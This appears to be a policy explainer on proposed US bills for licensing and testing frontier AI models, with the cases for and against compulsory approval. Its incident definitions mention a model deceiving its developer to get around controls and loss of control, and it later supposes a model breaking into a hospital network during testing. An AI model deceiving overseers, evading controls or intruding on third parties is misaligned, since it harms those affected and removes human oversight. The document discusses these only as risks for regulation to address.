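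The July bill treats four kinds of event as critical safety incidents: theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Only one of these requires anyone to have been hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

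Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that this version let developers themselves weigh the harms and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. The government could then step in, but it would have to oppose a decision the company had already made. Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill most closely resembles US approval of high-risk medical devices, because a developer would need government permission to release an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing, so the quality of the government's decision would depend on the quality of their tests. In September 2026, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* had argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

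The **SAFE AI** bill, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would require officials to test models even before a company used them internally. A model can do damage before anyone can buy it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

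SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as having an ambitious liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital would not have to show that the developer intended the break-in. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

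The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers would not have to meet the new standards until September 2028.

Passage is uncertain because Trump still opposed legislation in late September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would override state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this draft is weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

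### The case for licensing

Shavell's analysis supports approval before release when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and its developer has $500 billion in assets. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $500 million. If delaying release to fix the model would cost $2 billion in sales, a developer that considered only its own finances would release it without the fix.

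A release can also be impossible to reverse. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers the company controlled.

Voluntary promises also put the most careful developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and a rival with a similar model was not required to run the same tests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

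Another argument for a statute is that the government showed in June that it will block a model when it is alarmed enough. A statute could at least set out in advance what the tests are, who decides and how developers can appeal.

### The case against it

The strongest objection to compulsory testing is that nobody yet knows how to write the test. Regulators can ask that a breast scan program find 90% of tumours, but there is no agreed score at which a general-purpose model becomes too dangerous to release. China has numerical thresholds largely because it tests for answers that officials dislike, which are easier to recognise than a hidden ability to help build a weapon. A licence based on poor tests could give the public false confidence and help the developer defend itself before a jury.

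Delaying a model also harms people who would benefit from it. When Mythos 5 became unavailable, people defending computer networks lost it along with everyone else, and the same would happen with a model that was good at finding new medicines. American licences also would not stop people from downloading Chinese models, which weakens the protection and raises the cost to American companies.

Licensing also gives officials power over a technology that people use to read, write and argue. The Chinese system shows how a safety review can become a review of political opinions. An American government could favour companies that supported it. The choice of "trusted partners" in June already let officials decide who got a valuable product first. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it.

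A shortage of examiners is a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model but give it no power to block one. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so understaffing could let models through before their evaluations were finished.

This problem looks solvable because there are only about five leading developers. If each released a major model every two months and each evaluation took a month, three teams could do the work. But the number of evaluations would grow quickly if every update needed one. The institute suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

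The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* proposes keeping CAISI as a technical adviser and leaving licensing and enforcement to other officials. This would protect CAISI's working relationship with developers, who might share less with an agency that could punish them. But it would separate the technical experts from the officials who make decisions, as happened at the Federal Aviation Administration with the 737 MAX.

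In October the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed dividing the tests by expertise. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that government specialists might test whether a model helps design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might test whether it deceives its operators. Congress could start by making approval depend only on the weapons tests, because the possible harm there is greatest and the government has secret knowledge that private auditors lack. For other risks, it could require tests with published results, so that regulators could learn what a reasonable pass mark is before they refused anyone a licence.
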